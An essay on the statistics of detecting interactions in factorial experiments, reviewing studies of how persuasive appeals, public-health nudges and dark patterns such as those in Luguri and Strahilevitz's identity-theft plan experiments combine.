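√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, combines four separate rates, each from a quarter of the sample. Its standard error is

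√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample, so halving one takes four times as many people. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs 4 times the sample for the same power. An interaction half as large needs 16 times the sample, because its standard error has to be cut to a quarter.

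For a yes-or-no choice with choice rate p, σ is √(p(1 − p)), or about 0.384 when p is 18 percent. By convention, researchers aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With the usual 5 percent test, this requires the true effect to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. For a main effect of 5 percentage points, the standard error must be 5/2.8, or about 1.8 points. Setting 2σ/√N equal to that value gives a sample of about 1,850 people.

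| What the experiment should detect | People per version | People in all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of 5 points | 460 | 1,850 |
| Effect of 5 points from one tactic used alone | 930 | 3,700 |
| Interaction of 5 points | 1,850 | 7,400 |
| Interaction of 2.5 points | 7,400 | 29,600 |

The second row is included because people use "main effect" in two ways. Gelman usually means a tactic's effect averaged over versions with and without the other tactic. Others mean its effect when the other tactic is absent, which uses only half the sample and so has a larger standard error. The interaction's standard error is twice that of the first kind of main effect, but only 1.4 times that of the second.

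Definitions of the interaction vary too. Some statisticians use half the four-rate figure, which also halves the standard error. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a trial of seven therapy components whose planners chose a sample of 632 people to give 80 percent power to detect a main effect or an interaction of 0.2 standard deviations, at a looser 10 percent significance level. In a simple comparison of final scores, 632 people would be enough under the halved definition, but would give only about a 35 percent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2 under the four-rate definition.

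The factor of 16 also depends on Gelman's assumption that an interaction is typically half the size of the main effect. In his example, a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in another, so the main effect is 20 and the interaction is 10. If the effects were 30 and 10, detecting the interaction would take only 4 times the sample needed for the main effect, and if they were 40 and 0, it would take no more people than the main effect. Larger interactions therefore take fewer people to detect. A crossover like the one in the earlier invented example, where A helps alone but hurts alongside B, would take fewer than 500 people per version.

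Modest interactions require much larger samples. In the invented experiment with rates of 11, 16, 18 and 25 percent, the interaction was 2 percentage points. Detecting it would take about 11,100 people per version, compared with about 310 to detect A's average effect. A seller may only need to know whether using both tactics beats using the better one alone. Comparing 25 percent with 18 would take about 540 people in each of two groups, but it would not measure the interaction.

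The statistics blog Data Colada reaches similar numbers. If a simple two-group experiment needed 100 people, showing that a second factor eliminates the effect takes at least 400, and showing that a third factor prevents the second from doing so takes 1,600. If the second factor removes only 70 percent of the effect, each group must be about four times as large as in the original. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* lists sample sizes that rise from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624 as the interaction shrinks.

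Adding tactics also raises the risk of false positives, because there are more interactions to test. Four tactics have six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Someone who tests all eleven at the 5 percent level has about a 43 percent chance of at least one false positive even if no interaction exists. It is safer to name the one or two interactions of interest before collecting data.

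### When an interaction is not significant

Suppose an experimenter recruits 460 people per version, enough for a 5-point main effect, and the true interaction is 2.5 points. The standard error of the interaction is about 3.6 points, so the chance of a significant result is only about 10 percent. Nine times in ten, the experimenter will report no significant interaction, and readers may conclude that the tactics' effects add.

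Such a result establishes little because its confidence interval is wide. Even if the estimated interaction were exactly zero, the 95 percent interval would run from about −7 to +7 points. If two tactics each add 5 points alone, their combined effect could then be anywhere from about 3 points, less than either tactic alone, to about 17 points, far more than their sum of 10.

The occasional significant result is also misleading because it tends to exaggerate the effect. With a standard error of 3.6 points, an estimate has to reach about 7 points to be significant. In Gelman's simulation of this situation, the significant estimates averaged more than three times the true effect, or about 8.6 points for a true interaction of 2.5 points. A large interaction found with small groups, like the one in Manhardt and Duane's box-opening game, is therefore probably exaggerated if it is real at all.

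To show that two effects add, an experimenter has to choose in advance the smallest interaction that would matter, then use an equivalence test to rule out any interaction that large or larger. With a margin of 2.5 points, the usual version consists of two one-sided tests, one against interactions of +2.5 or more and one against interactions of −2.5 or less. Both tests pass at the 5 percent level when the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −2.5 and +2.5.

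If the true interaction is zero and the choice rate is near 18 percent, showing with 80 percent power that the interaction is within 2.5 percentage points of zero requires about 8,100 people per version. This is slightly more than detecting an interaction of 2.5 points would require. Widening the margin to 5 points reduces the number to about 2,000. An experiment too small to detect an interaction of a given size is therefore also too small to rule one out. The margin applies only to the scale on which it is set, because effects that add in percentage points generally do not multiply in odds.

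Equivalence testing distinguishes a negligible interaction from an inconclusive estimate, both of which can be "not significant". A confidence interval from −1 to +1 point supports additivity for most practical purposes, while one from −7 to +7 is inconclusive. In a very large experiment, an interaction can be both significant and negligible, as with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5 points.

The same caution applies to effects other than interactions. Luguri and Strahilevitz randomly varied the monthly price of their identity-theft plan and found acceptance of 19.8 percent at $8.99 and 17.3 percent at $38.99. Strahilevitz's slides for California's privacy regulator concluded that cost "didn't matter", but the difference had a p-value of 0.09, which implies a 95 percent interval from roughly a 0.4-point rise in acceptance to a 5.4-point fall. The data suggest that people were remarkably insensitive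 to price, but the higher price could still have put off more than a fifth of those who would have accepted the lower one.

### Leaving interactions out of the analysis

Experimenters can analyse a factorial design as if the tactics did not interact, by estimating one effect per tactic and leaving out the terms for combinations. Economists call this the short model, and the model with every interaction the long model.

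With equal groups, the short model's estimate for tactic A is the average of its effect without B and its effect with B. In the crossover example, those effects are +5 and −4 points, so the short model gives half a point. A reader would conclude that A hardly matters, which is wrong whether or not the screen includes B. In the other invented experiment, the effects are 5 and 7 points, so the short model's estimate of 6 is off by only 1 point in either case.

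In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) examined 27 factorial experiments published in the five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017. Nineteen of the experiments used the short model, which omits interactions between treatments. When they reanalyzed those nineteen with the interactions included, more than half of the results lost statistical significance.

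This does not mean that more than half were false, since the long model's less precise estimates will make some true effects lose significance. In a two-by-two experiment, its estimate of a tactic's effect alone has a standard error about 1.4 times that of the short model's average. The short model gets its extra power by assuming that there are no interactions. If there are, its tests are wrong for anyone who wants to know what a tactic does by itself.

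If a test for an interaction has 10 percent power, an experimenter who drops the interaction whenever it isn't significant will drop a real one nine times in ten, and then report the results of the short model, which omits it, with too much confidence. Muralidharan and colleagues show that newer econometric methods can improve on the power of the long model, which includes the interactions, so researchers have alternatives to assuming there are none.

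The average effect is sometimes the right one to use. It describes what a tactic does when the other tactics are each present half the time, as in the experiment, but real websites do not set their defaults at random. If nearly all sites use a preselected option, an official considering a ban on popularity claims there needs to know the claim's effect when that option is present, which the short model does not estimate.

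### Real stakes and people who leave

Researchers can recruit large samples most easily when nothing is at stake, for instance by asking people online what they would click, but their answers may not predict real choices well. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) suggests that people in consent experiments share data more readily because they expect researchers to protect it. It also cites a 2022 survey in which Bielova warns that many cookie-banner experiments have small samples and that participants have grown used to clicking "accept" because so many real banners offer no meaningful choice.

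If such habits raise acceptance on the plain version, fewer people are left for the tactics to persuade, and the tactics may seem to interfere with each other, as in the threshold model. Participants may also react differently to particular tactics. Someone paid to finish a survey might sit patiently through extra screens or accept at once to get past them.

To make the stakes feel real, Luguri and Strahilevitz told participants that they had identified them from their phone number and other details, had signed them up for the plan with a partner company, and would charge a monthly fee after a free trial. They revealed the deception only at the end. Participants may have responded weakly to price because some did not believe they would be billed, or because the free month made the bill seem remote, since 73.7 percent said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel after it. The experiment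 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Tactics can also drive people out of an experiment before they choose. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment, 1.5 percent of people left during the mild version and 11.1 percent during the aggressive one. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they stop being comparable if annoyed people leave one group and not the other.

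Excluding people who leave is especially troublesome when estimating interactions, because the screen with the most tactics is the most likely to drive people away. Suppose that in the experiment with rates of 11 percent for neither tactic, 16 and 18 percent for each alone, and 25 percent for both, a tenth of those who saw both tactics closed the page, and all of them would have refused. Counting only the people who stayed would raise the rate for the combination from 25 to 27.8 percent and the apparent interaction from 2 to 4.8 percentage points, even though nobody's choice had changed.

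Researchers can correct for drop-out by counting everyone assigned to a version and treating those who leave as refusals. This is realistic for a shop, since a customer who closes the page has bought nothing. It lowers acceptance in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment from 26 to 25 percent for the mild version and from 42 to 37 percent for the aggressive one. If everyone who left the aggressive version had accepted instead, its rate would be about 48 percent. Even the lowest of these figures is more than twice the control group's 11 percent, so drop-out cannot explain the effect of either version, but it makes the gap between them uncertain by several percentage points.

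## Experiments that combine persuasive messages and nudges

A combination of tactics can work better than no tactic, and better than its component tactics do on average, but still work worse than the best of them alone. Researchers who combine messages and nudges have made different comparisons, which explains some of their disagreement about whether combinations work.

### Expert and peer advice

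In the plane-crash experiment, Kaptein and Duplinsky gave all 44 students the same six suggestions for re-ranking the survival items but varied who the suggestions supposedly came from. They scored each student, out of 28, on how far the student moved the items towards the suggested positions. They intended the expert to be the stronger source, and in a pre-test 144 of 145 other students preferred the expert's advice to that of fellow students.

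A second experiment, with 48 students, used more evenly matched sources. The researchers replaced the arctic expert with a doctor and adjusted the wording until students in a pre-test split almost evenly, with 32 choosing the doctor and 37 choosing other students.

| Source of the advice | Average score, arctic expert | Average score, doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Expert or doctor alone | 23.6 | 19.5 |
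| Other students alone | 9.3 | 18.5 |
| Both, mostly agreeing | 16.8 | 21.1 |
| Both, mostly disagreeing | 17.6 | 12.3 |

In the first experiment, adding the students' agreement to the expert's advice apparently lowered the score by about 7 points. (The article's table of comparisons swaps the 16.8 and 17.6, but both are well below 23.6.) The combined scores are close to 16.5, the midpoint between the expert's score and the students' score, as they would be if people averaged the strength of the two sources. Kaptein and Duplinsky also suggest that the extra advice made participants more sceptical, or that the weaker source made the stronger one less credible.

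The statistical evidence for this loss is thin. The article reports p-values of 0.046 and 0.032 for the comparisons between the expert alone and the two combined groups. It describes them as Bonferroni-corrected, meaning multiplied by the number of comparisons to allow for chance findings, but they are the uncorrected values. With six comparisons, the corrected values would be about 0.28 and 0.19. Comparing the expert group with all 22 students who had both sources gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is some evidence of a loss, but only ten people heard from the expert alone.

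When the sources were equally attractive, the agreeing pair had the highest score, 1.6 points above the doctor alone, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 points worse to 8 points better. Kaptein and Duplinsky conclude that combining the sources brought no benefit, but 12 people per group were too few to rule out a large one. The disagreeing pair's poor score is less surprising, because the other students contradicted the doctor on five of the six suggestions, which is closer to a tactic working against the advice than to two tactics supporting it.

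Both experiments used the same wording for peer advice, yet the score for peer advice alone doubled from 9.3 to 18.5. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, even in groups of 12. The volunteers came from different pools, with computer science students only in the first, which may have contributed to the gap. A researcher who had pre-tested peer advice on one pool would have misjudged its strength in the other.

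### The search adverts

The third experiment had far more people. Kaptein and Duplinsky bought six Google search adverts, all headed "Participate in a study!" Three used one appeal each, and the other three used all the appeals in different orders.

| Appeal in the advert | Views | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds have taken the study | 25,825 | 123 | 0.48% |
| Professor Ford recommends it | 24,509 | 61 | 0.25% |
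| Only 18 hours left | 37,022 | 132 | 0.36% |
| All three, hundreds first | 23,546 | 52 | 0.22% |
| All three, professor first | 21,390 | 51 | 0.24% |
| All three, deadline first | 64,810 | 92 | 0.14% |

Together, the single-appeal adverts drew 316 clicks from 87,356 views, or 0.36 percent, and the three-appeal adverts drew 195 from 109,746, or 0.18 percent. The gap is too large to be due to chance. About 66 percent of the people who clicked on a single-appeal advert went on to rate at least one picture in the study, compared with 54 percent of those who clicked on a three-appeal advert, so the single appeals did not simply attract idle clicks.

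Kaptein and Duplinsky advise marketers to find the best single appeal and use only that. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that these three combined adverts drew fewer clicks than these three single ones. Every advert had an appeal, so we can't tell whether the combinations did better or worse than a plain advert would have. No advert had exactly two appeals. All three combinations included Professor Ford, the weakest appeal, and two of them did about as well as Ford alone. If the name of an unknown professor put people off, that one tactic could have caused much of the drop in clicks.

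The adverts also differed in wording. A single-appeal advert included the words "only 18 hours left to participate in this study". The combined adverts had to fit three appeals into the same 140 characters, and one read "100s participated, and Professor Ford recommends it. Only 18 hours left." Someone skimming search results might not work out what had 18 hours left. This is a drawback of combining messages in a small space, but it is weak evidence of what happens when a seller has room to make each point properly.

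The researchers also meant to rotate the adverts evenly, which would have given each about 33,000 views, but the combined advert that began with the deadline got almost twice that and had the lowest click rate. Weighting all six adverts equally changes the comparison only to 0.36 against 0.20 percent, so the imbalance does not explain the gap. It does raise the question of how Google decided who saw which advert.

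#### When the platform chooses the audience

Advertising platforms try to show each advert to the people most likely to respond to it. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains that the platforms' algorithms keep doing this during tests, so different adverts reach different mixes of people. Researchers call this divergent delivery. A difference in clicks may therefore come from the audience and not the advert.

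Suppose that students click on 1 percent of adverts for studies, whatever the wording, and everyone else clicks on 0.1 percent. If students make up 30 percent of one advert's audience and 10 percent of another's, the click rates will be 0.37 and 0.19 percent. This is almost exactly the gap in the Google experiment, even though the two adverts in this example are equally persuasive.

In 2018, Braun and Schwartz tested recruitment adverts for the City of Detroit on Facebook, whose algorithm showed different adverts to different mixes of people. They crossed three careers with two headlines and two styles of text. Women made up 52.2 percent of the people who saw the adverts for a domestic violence officer and 47.4 percent of those who saw the adverts for a patrol officer. The style of text made a small difference too, with women making up 50.3 percent of the audience for emotional text and 49.2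 percent for rational text. Researchers could correct for gender, which Facebook reported, but not for the many traits that its algorithm used and did not disclose.

If the platform withholds each advert from a control group, researchers can get a fair estimate of that advert's effect on its own audience. This solves only part of the problem, because the audiences still differ from one advert to the next.

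Larger data from Meta, Facebook's owner, confirm the pattern. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 tests that compared adverts with each other. In 22 percent of their comparisons of audience traits, the groups differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. In 3,204 tests that compared an advert with no advert, only 0.16 percent of the comparisons showed a difference that large. They found no imbalance in 20 tests in which the advertiser had given every advert the same settings, including where it appeared. Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time, but their main finding weakens the case for treating tests between adverts as clean experiments.

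Kaptein and Duplinsky published their results in 2013 and used a different platform, so nobody can say how much divergent delivery affected them. A safer design would use the platform only to send people to a single web page, and would randomise the appeals on that page.

### Recalled attempts and scripted ones

Management researchers had reached opposite conclusions about combinations two decades earlier. Falbe and Yukl (1992), in *Consequences for Managers of Using Single Influence Tactics and Combinations of Tactics*, analysed incidents at work described by the people someone had tried to influence. They coded nine tactics and three outcomes: resistance, compliance and commitment. According to Kaptein and Duplinsky's summary, several tactics worked better in combination or in sequence than alone. In Barry and Shapiro's controlled experiment, *Influence Tactics in Combination*, published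 the same year, combinations repeatedly lowered compliance.

The choice of comparison could explain part of this. In a table adapted from Falbe and Yukl in an Open Education Alberta textbook, rational persuasion made up 54 percent of uses and won commitment in 23 percent of cases. Consultation, or asking the person to help shape the plan, made up only 2 percent of uses but won commitment in 55 percent of cases. If a manager used both tactics and won commitment in 55 percent of cases, the combination would be more than twice as effective as rational persuasion alone but no more effective than consultation alone.

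Managers also choose when to combine tactics, and may do so when they have prepared well, have a strong case or know the other person, all of which would help a plain request too. Falbe and Yukl acknowledged that most of their incidents were first attempts, and Kaptein and Duplinsky think this may make single tactics look worse than they are. Memory could also distort the results if people who came to support a request remember more of the reasons for it than people who refused.

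Experimenters avoid these problems by assigning combinations of tactics at random, but they lose the manager's judgement about which tactics go together. Barry and Shapiro studied hard tactics, such as pressure, and soft ones, such as flattery, along with offers of exchange. A script can combine pressure with flattery when a tactful manager would choose only one. Combinations chosen by people who know their colleagues could therefore succeed even if scripted ones tend to fail. The randomised evidence deserves more weight for estimating the effect of adding a tactic to an otherwise identical request. The experimental setting is also closer to that of a website that shows everyone the same screen.

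### Three claims or four

Shu and Carlson came closer to testing why a combination fails, because they varied both the number of claims and how much reason people had to be suspicious. According to Priceonomics, university students read positive descriptions of products or people. Some read that a cereal was healthier, tastier, crunchier and sweeter than others, as well as organic and made with better ingredients, while others read only a few of these claims. The description came either from the cereal's packaging or from an objective source such as the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The students rated how convinced they were from 1 to 7.

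The peak at three claims appeared only when readers knew that the source wanted to persuade them, which helps to distinguish suspicion from dilution as the reason the fourth claim hurt. If the fourth claim hurt only because it was weaker than the others, it should also have hurt in the objective description.

Shu and Carlson argue that three claims work best because people treat three items as a complete set. CBIA's *In Marketing Three's a Charm* cites their earlier finding that people become most willing to call a run of events a streak after the third event, such as a third coin toss landing heads. A fourth claim then looks like trying too hard. Sales & Marketing Management quotes their conclusion that beyond three, "the full set of claims is seen with skepticism". The fourth claim therefore lowers the value of the first three, which is a strong form of interference.

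It is less clear whether the same limit applies to different kinds of tactic. In *Stacked effects*, a master's thesis, Klaassen (2023) showed 115 people mock-up accommodation offers with appeals to consensus, scarcity and authority, the same three that Kaptein and Duplinsky used in their Google adverts. Compared with a single appeal, all three together improved people's attitude to the offer and their intention to buy, but did not significantly change how credible they found the offer or how much they thought it was worth. Each participant saw several versions, which makes it easier to guess what the researcher is looking for, and nobody spent any money. Still, the result fits a peak at three, whereas the Google adverts did worse with three appeals than with one, so a limit of three claims cannot explain the Google result.

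The content of the claims may matter as well as their number. The 2012 experiments by Feiler, Tost and Grant mixed selfish and altruistic reasons in one appeal. Influence at Work, a training company, cites these experiments and Shu and Carlson's work on its site as evidence that extra justifications can increase resistance. Someone who gives to charity out of kindness may not want to hear how they would benefit.

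Newer work complicates the suspicion account. Bergman, Hussein, Catapano and Tormala found that giving many arguments makes people see the speaker as both more expert and more intent on persuading them (*Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper*, 2025, cited in Rinaldo, *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard*). As in Catapano's restaurant reviews, these impressions have opposite effects on persuasion, so a fourth argument could help, hurt or make no difference, depending on which effect is stronger.

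### Vaccination in Haryana

The largest test of combinations comes from public health. In Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2025), *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge*, the researchers worked with the government of Haryana, in northern India, where many parents started their children's vaccinations but did not finish them. The experiment ran from December 2016 to November 2017 and crossed three ways of encouraging parents to return:

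- Mobile phone credit for each vaccination, with either a high or a low total, and paid either at a flat rate or on a rising scale that saved most of the reward for the last injections. Some villages had no credit, which makes five options.
- Six local ambassadors per village, whom the researchers asked to pass on information. They were random villagers, people whom neighbours named as good at spreading news ("information hubs"), people whom neighbours trusted, or people who were both. Some villages had no ambassadors, which again makes five options.
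- Text and voice reminders for a third of the families, two-thirds of them or none.

The full experiment had 75 combinations (5 × 5 × 3) across 915 villages. That is an average of about 12 villages per combination, far too few to estimate each interaction reliably.

#### Pooling similar combinations

Banerjee and colleagues reduced the number of combinations by using the data to determine which doses mattered. Their method treats each combination as a series of increases in dose and tests whether each increase makes a difference. For example, it tests whether reminding two-thirds of families works better than reminding one-third when information hubs and rising rewards are already in place. If an increase makes no detectable difference, the method merges the two versions. If a whole combination does not work detectably better than the ordinary vaccination programme, the method merges it with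 the control group.

The method merges only different doses of the same set of tactics, so it never merges hubs plus reminders with hubs alone to estimate the effect of hubs. Muralidharan and colleagues found that mistake in analyses that left out interactions.

The researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that sets weak effects to exactly zero, to pick the steps that matter. LASSO can select the wrong variables when they overlap, as they do here, because every village with a high dose also counts as having at least a low one. The researchers first transformed the data to remove this overlap. They set a very strict threshold because they did not want a government to adopt a policy based on a false positive. Four pooled combinations remained, and the researchers estimated their effects with ordinary regression.

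The best combination used information hubs, rising rewards of either size, and reminders at either level. It raised measles vaccinations by 4.02 per village per month from a base of 7.32, an increase of 55 percent.

#### Correcting for picking the winner

That estimate is probably too high, because the option with the highest estimate usually ranks first partly by luck. If 75 policies all had no effect, the highest of 75 independent estimates would still be about 2.4 standard errors above zero on average, compared with about one standard error for four policies. Pooling therefore reduces this "winner's curse" even before any statistical correction.

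Banerjee and colleagues then applied a correction that shrinks the top policy's estimated effect more when the second-best policy is close behind. The second-best policy, which combined trusted ambassadors, high rising rewards and reminders, had raised vaccinations by 44 percent. The correction cut the top policy's estimated gain from 4.02 to 3.26 vaccinations, or from 55 to 44 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 0.32 to 6.25 vaccinations. The combination very probably worked, but its true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, the top policy came first 77 percent of the time.

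#### Did the parts need each other?

Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the tactics reinforced one another, because their method selected hubs, rewards and reminders only as parts of combinations. They had predicted part of this before the experiment. A villager can pass on news of free phone credit more easily than a vague message that vaccination is useful. The tactics interact by stages, with the hub making sure that people hear about the reward and the reward giving them a reason to go.

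But a tactic that wasn't selected may still have a small effect, because the method assumes that any real effect is large enough to detect and so can discard small ones. In a simpler analysis without interactions, hubs added 1.89 vaccinations on average, and the high rising reward added nearly the same. Those two effects sum to about 3.8, which lies between the corrected and uncorrected estimates for the winning combination. The averages come partly from villages that had other tactics too, so they may already include some of the interaction, but they are compatible with effects that roughly add up. The evidence that the combination beat the ordinary programme is much stronger than the evidence that its tactics depended on each other to work.

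The best combination also depends on whether the goal is to maximise total vaccinations or vaccinations per dollar. Adding rewards to hubs and reminders increased the total, but the version with rewards produced 36.0 vaccinations per $1,000, compared with 43.6 for the ordinary programme, mainly because the government had to pay parents who would have come anyway. Hubs and reminders without rewards were the only policy to improve on the ordinary programme by that measure, raising vaccinations per dollar by 9.1 percent.

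### Two reports on electricity use

An experiment with 42,100 households allows a more direct comparison between a combination of nudges and the sum of its parts. In *Testing for crowd out in social nudges*, Brandon, List and colleagues (2018) studied electricity use during "peak load events", when demand strains the grid. The peak energy report was a nudge to save electricity during these events, and the home energy report was a nudge to use less in general.

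Metcalfe, one of the researchers, says they looked for crowding out, in which the combined effect is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. The peak report cut consumption during the events by 3.8 percent and the home report cut it by 2.1 percent. Households that received both cut consumption by 6.8 percent, more than the 5.9 percent sum of the separate effects.

Sending both reports had a slightly larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, but Brandon and colleagues claim only that crowding out was limited. Their caution is justified because the gap of 0.9 percentage points is small next to the effects themselves, and estimates of interactions are noisy even in large experiments. More usefully for a utility, sending both reports saved about 80 percent more electricity at peak times than sending the better one alone.

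Other experiments with public-spirited goals had similar results. *How employees can break out of their learning comfort zone*, on nudges in Chinese workplaces, cites a study in which farmers were more willing to adopt a smartphone app after hearing that others approved of it, or after receiving a message about social signalling. The two messages together had a significantly larger effect.

However, short-term results may not last. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026), in *Do The Effects of Nudges Persist?*, use 38 field experiments to test whether long-term energy savings come from habits or from new equipment. They compare homes after the original residents have moved out, since people take their habits with them but often leave the equipment behind. They do not test combinations of nudges, but the source of the savings matters for how effects combine. The effects of two reports could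 add up during one peak event but overlap over several years if both reports eventually prompt a household to buy the same thermostat.

### When adding a tactic helped

To make the experiments comparable, the table compares each combination with its best single part. This slightly favours the single tactics, because choosing the best one after seeing the results tends to overstate its effect a little (the winner's curse). The single-tactic figure for vaccination is an average effect, so that comparison is approximate.

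| Experiment | Best part alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic expert and students (score) | 23.6 | 16.8 |
| Doctor and students (score) | 19.5 | 21.1 |
| Google adverts (click rate) | 0.48% | 0.18% |
| Vaccination (extra injections per village per month) | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Electricity (saving at peak times) | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Adding a tactic helped most clearly when it served a different purpose from the others. In Haryana, the reward gave parents a reason to come and the ambassadors spread the word. One of the two energy reports encouraged saving at particular hours, and the other encouraged saving all year. Each tactic also had its own space, so nobody had to shorten one to make room for another.

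The second tactic had no clear effect when it mostly repeated the first. Students who already had a doctor's advice learned little from hearing that other students agreed, but the experiment was small and could have missed a useful gain.

Combining tactics made them less effective when a weak source was added to a strong one, when three appeals shared one line of text, and when a fourth claim came from someone with an obvious motive. Contradiction between two sources also reduced the effect, at least when the sources were equally attractive.

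These conditions are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. The combinations that helped came from a government and a utility, dealt with vaccination and energy saving, and reached people through different channels. Those that hurt mostly came from advertisers or a researcher's web page, and put their appeals in a single message. Comparing the studies therefore cannot show whether the source, the goal or the lack of space made the difference. The evidence is strongest for suspicion, because Shu and Carlson varied the source while keeping the type of claim the same. Nobody has tested the other conditions this way, for instance by giving the same three appeals one line in some adverts and a full page in others.

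None of these experiments included extra steps to decline or a preselected option like the one on the backup screen. People have to notice a message and find it at least somewhat credible before it can persuade them, so suspicion can weaken it. A preselected option can work on customers who never read the screen, and suspicion doesn't protect them.

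## Experiments that combine dark patterns

The chapter "How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined" in Brignull's book on deceptive design (online at Deceptive Patterns) relies on the first of two experiments by Luguri and Strahilevitz. That experiment leaves little doubt that several dark patterns together can sell far more than a plain offer. But nobody in it saw any of the patterns alone, so it can't test whether combining them makes them more harmful. The second experiment tested the patterns both alone and in pairs.

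### Three ways to decline a plan

Luguri and Strahilevitz's first experiment had 1,963 participants, matched to the online adult population of the United States on race, age, gender, region and education. They spent about ten minutes answering questions about themselves and their views on privacy. They then read that a computer was calculating their "privacy propensity score", and all of them were told that they had a heightened concern about privacy. After that, they read that they had been enrolled in an identity-theft protection plan. Participants were in three groups, which differed only in what they had to do to get out of the plan.

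The control group chose between "Accept" and "Decline". In the mild version, the option to accept was in bold and marked "recommended", and the alternative was "Other options". Screens reproduced by Deceptive Patterns show that people who chose "Other options" then had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The next page asked them for a reason, such as "My credit rating is already bad", and gave them one more chance to sign up. So the mild version combined at least four tactics: a recommendation label, bold type, extra steps to decline and shaming wording.

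The aggressive version added as many as three screens of text about identity theft, with ten-second timers, followed by a prompt to confirm the refusal. On that prompt, "Yes" confirmed the refusal and "No, cancel" enrolled the person. Anyone who clicked "No, cancel" thinking it would cancel the plan was enrolled, so some of the acceptances may be mistakes.

| Measure | Control | Mild | Aggressive |
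|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the plan | 11.3% | 25.8% | 41.9% |
| Accepted, counting people who left as refusals | 11% | 25% | 37.2% |
| Average mood (higher is worse) | 2.96 | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Expressed anger | 5.7% | 6.1% | 12.8% |
| Felt free to refuse (7 = perfectly free) | 6.2 | 5.8 | 4.7 |

The mild version raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points, and the aggressive version raised it by a further 16.1. If the three groups were about the same size, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 10 to 19 points for the first gain and 11 to 21 for the second. On net, the tactics accounted for 56 percent of acceptances in the mild version and 73 percent in the aggressive one.

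The extra screens in the aggressive version raised acceptance by more percentage points than the mild tactics did, but in the threshold model they had a smaller effect on people's inclination to accept. The mild tactics raised that inclination by 0.56 standard deviations, and the extra screens raised it by a further 0.45, or by 0.35 if people who left count as refusals. The extra screens increased acceptance as much as they did partly because the mild tactics had already brought more people close to accepting.

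The control group's screen was also not fully neutral, because everyone had just read that they were unusually concerned about privacy and that they were already enrolled. Both messages probably made the plan harder to turn down, so the control group's acceptance rate of 11.3 percent may be higher than it would have been without them. The experiment therefore measured what the tactics added to the effect of these messages.

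### Anger and departures

The mild version did not make people measurably angrier. With groups of about 650, the 95 percent interval for the difference in expressed anger runs from about 2 points lower than in the control group to 3 points higher, which is good evidence against a large immediate backlash. The aggressive version roughly doubled the share of people who expressed anger. Its true effect may be larger, because people who left early were never asked about their mood.

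People noticed something in the mild version, since they felt slightly less free to refuse. The average rating fell from 6.2 to 5.8 on the seven-point scale, and Luguri and Strahilevitz report that the differences among the three groups were significant. Some participants may have felt steered but not minded enough to complain.

The bad moods came entirely from people who declined the plan. This does not show that people who give in don't mind aggressive tactics, because participants chose which group they were in and the two groups met different amounts of pressure. In the aggressive version, someone who accepted on the first screen never saw the timers, while someone who held out saw all of them.

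Luguri and Strahilevitz infer from the lack of backlash that companies using mild dark patterns make substantial profits. For every 1,000 people, the mild version produced 140 extra enrolments, and 15 people left. The aggressive version produced 120 more enrolments than the mild one, but 96 more people left, so a company that wants to keep its customers might well choose the mild version. However, the experimenters asked about mood within minutes of the decision and revealed the deception before anyone could receive a bill. A customer who finds an unexpected $8.99 charge two months later may be much angrier than the participants were, and may cancel or complain.

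### Education

Luguri and Strahilevitz also report that less educated people were more susceptible to the mild version, and they treat this as a reason for regulating mild dark patterns in particular. In the first experiment, education had no significant relationship with acceptance in the control group, but among people who faced dark patterns, the less educated accepted significantly more often. With controls for income and other traits, the relationship remained significant in the mild version but not in the aggressive one. This is weak evidence that the effect of education differed between the two versions, because one result can narrowly pass a significance test and a very similar one narrowly fail it.

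The second experiment offers less support than it first appears to. The table shows the acceptance rates in Strahilevitz's slides.

| Education | Control | Dark patterns | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 |
| Some college or associate's degree | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 |
| Bachelor's or graduate degree | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 |

Unlike in the first experiment, the least educated group accepted least often when they saw dark patterns. They still had the largest gain, because their acceptance rate in the control column was only 7.2 percent. If that column covers only the 190 or so people who saw the plain screen, each education group in it may have just 60 or 70 people, which would mean about five of the least educated accepted. Another five acceptances would have removed most of the difference between the groups.

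However, Schaffner, Heysen and Chetty conclude in *A Systematic Review of User Experiments Measuring the Effects of Dark Patterns* (2026) that significant correlations between the effects of dark patterns and personal characteristics are uncommon. Even if people with less education don't sign up for unwanted subscriptions more often, each one may harm them more, because it takes a larger share of a low income.

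### Twenty versions of one offer

The second experiment used five wordings and four sets of answer buttons. One wording and one set of buttons were plain, so the experiment tested four wording tactics and three format tactics.

| Tactic | What participants saw |
|---|---|
| Hidden information | A "free" month with an asterisk, and the price in small grey print at the bottom |
| Popularity claim | 1,657 other participants had accepted in the last three weeks |
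| Scarcity wording | Only three trial memberships were left, and the offer would expire in 60 seconds |
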